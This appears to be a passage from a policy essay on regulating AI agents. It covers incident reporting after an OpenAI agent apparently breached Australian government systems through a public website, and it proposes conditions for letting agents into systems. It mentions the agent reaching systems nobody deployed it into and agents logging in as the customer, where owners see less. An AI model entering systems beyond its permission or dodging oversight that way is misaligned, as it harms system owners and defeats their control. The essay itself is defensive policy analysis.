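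A duty to report would not have been enough to fix what went wrong in the last nine days. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, until a daily check. An AI company that has to report an incident needs an address that somebody monitors day and night, with a rule about whom to alert next.

System owners also need a duty to report suspicious activity and a channel for doing so. One agency may notice a few strange requests and think nothing of them. If the other health body had reported the failed attempt in June, and Services Australia had checked its own logs in response, the government might have found the breach before OpenAI did. No single owner can spot a pattern across several systems, so the reports have to go to one central body. Whoever receives them also needs a way to contact the AI company, which an agent ID would help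 identify.

American guidance covers part of this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, advises companies to create channels for reports from affected outsiders, coordinate with those affected, and notify the government. But the ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. In Australia, the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

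### Does slow digitization give regulators time?

The preparation needed before agents can be used gives regulators some time, mainly to write rules about agents that organizations choose to deploy. A hospital that wants an agent to schedule operations has to prepare its records, permissions and checks, which may take years. During that time, a health regulator can study early users and decide which actions need a doctor's approval.

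An outside agent can reach an organization before the organization adopts agents of its own. The Australian government hadn't decided to deploy OpenAI's agent, which needed only a website that was already online. Nearly every large organization has a website, including those that still do most of their work on paper. So a country whose hospitals use few agents can still need protection against agents that enter hospital systems from outside.

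Regulators have even less time to act in AI research, which is already digital. They may need much of that time, since open banking took years to become common in Britain, and standards for agents involve many more parties than one industry in one country. They may also have less time than past technologies suggest, because agents are reducing the cost of digitizing work. It makes sense to begin with measures that don't require everyone to agree, such as incident reporting and spending limits, while developing shared identity standards.

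### Conditions for opening a system

An owner who opens a system to agents should set conditions that depend on what an agent can do there. An agent that reads a shop's opening hours doesn't need to identify anyone, and a limit on requests is enough. An agent that reads private records should have its own credential with an expiry date, and the system should log what it does. An agent that changes records should also have a person or company that answers for it. For actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a large payment, the owner should set a cap or require a separate approval.

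The same conditions should apply when a law forces an owner to admit agents. Without them, the owner would have to accept risks it couldn't control, and could reasonably argue against opening the system.

Conditions on access can also weaken oversight, because every extra form or fee makes an agent more likely to work through its user's screen, where the owner sees less. If an owner demands a $10,000 security audit before an agent may track a parcel, agents will probably log in as the customer instead. NIST similarly concludes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way is also the easy one.
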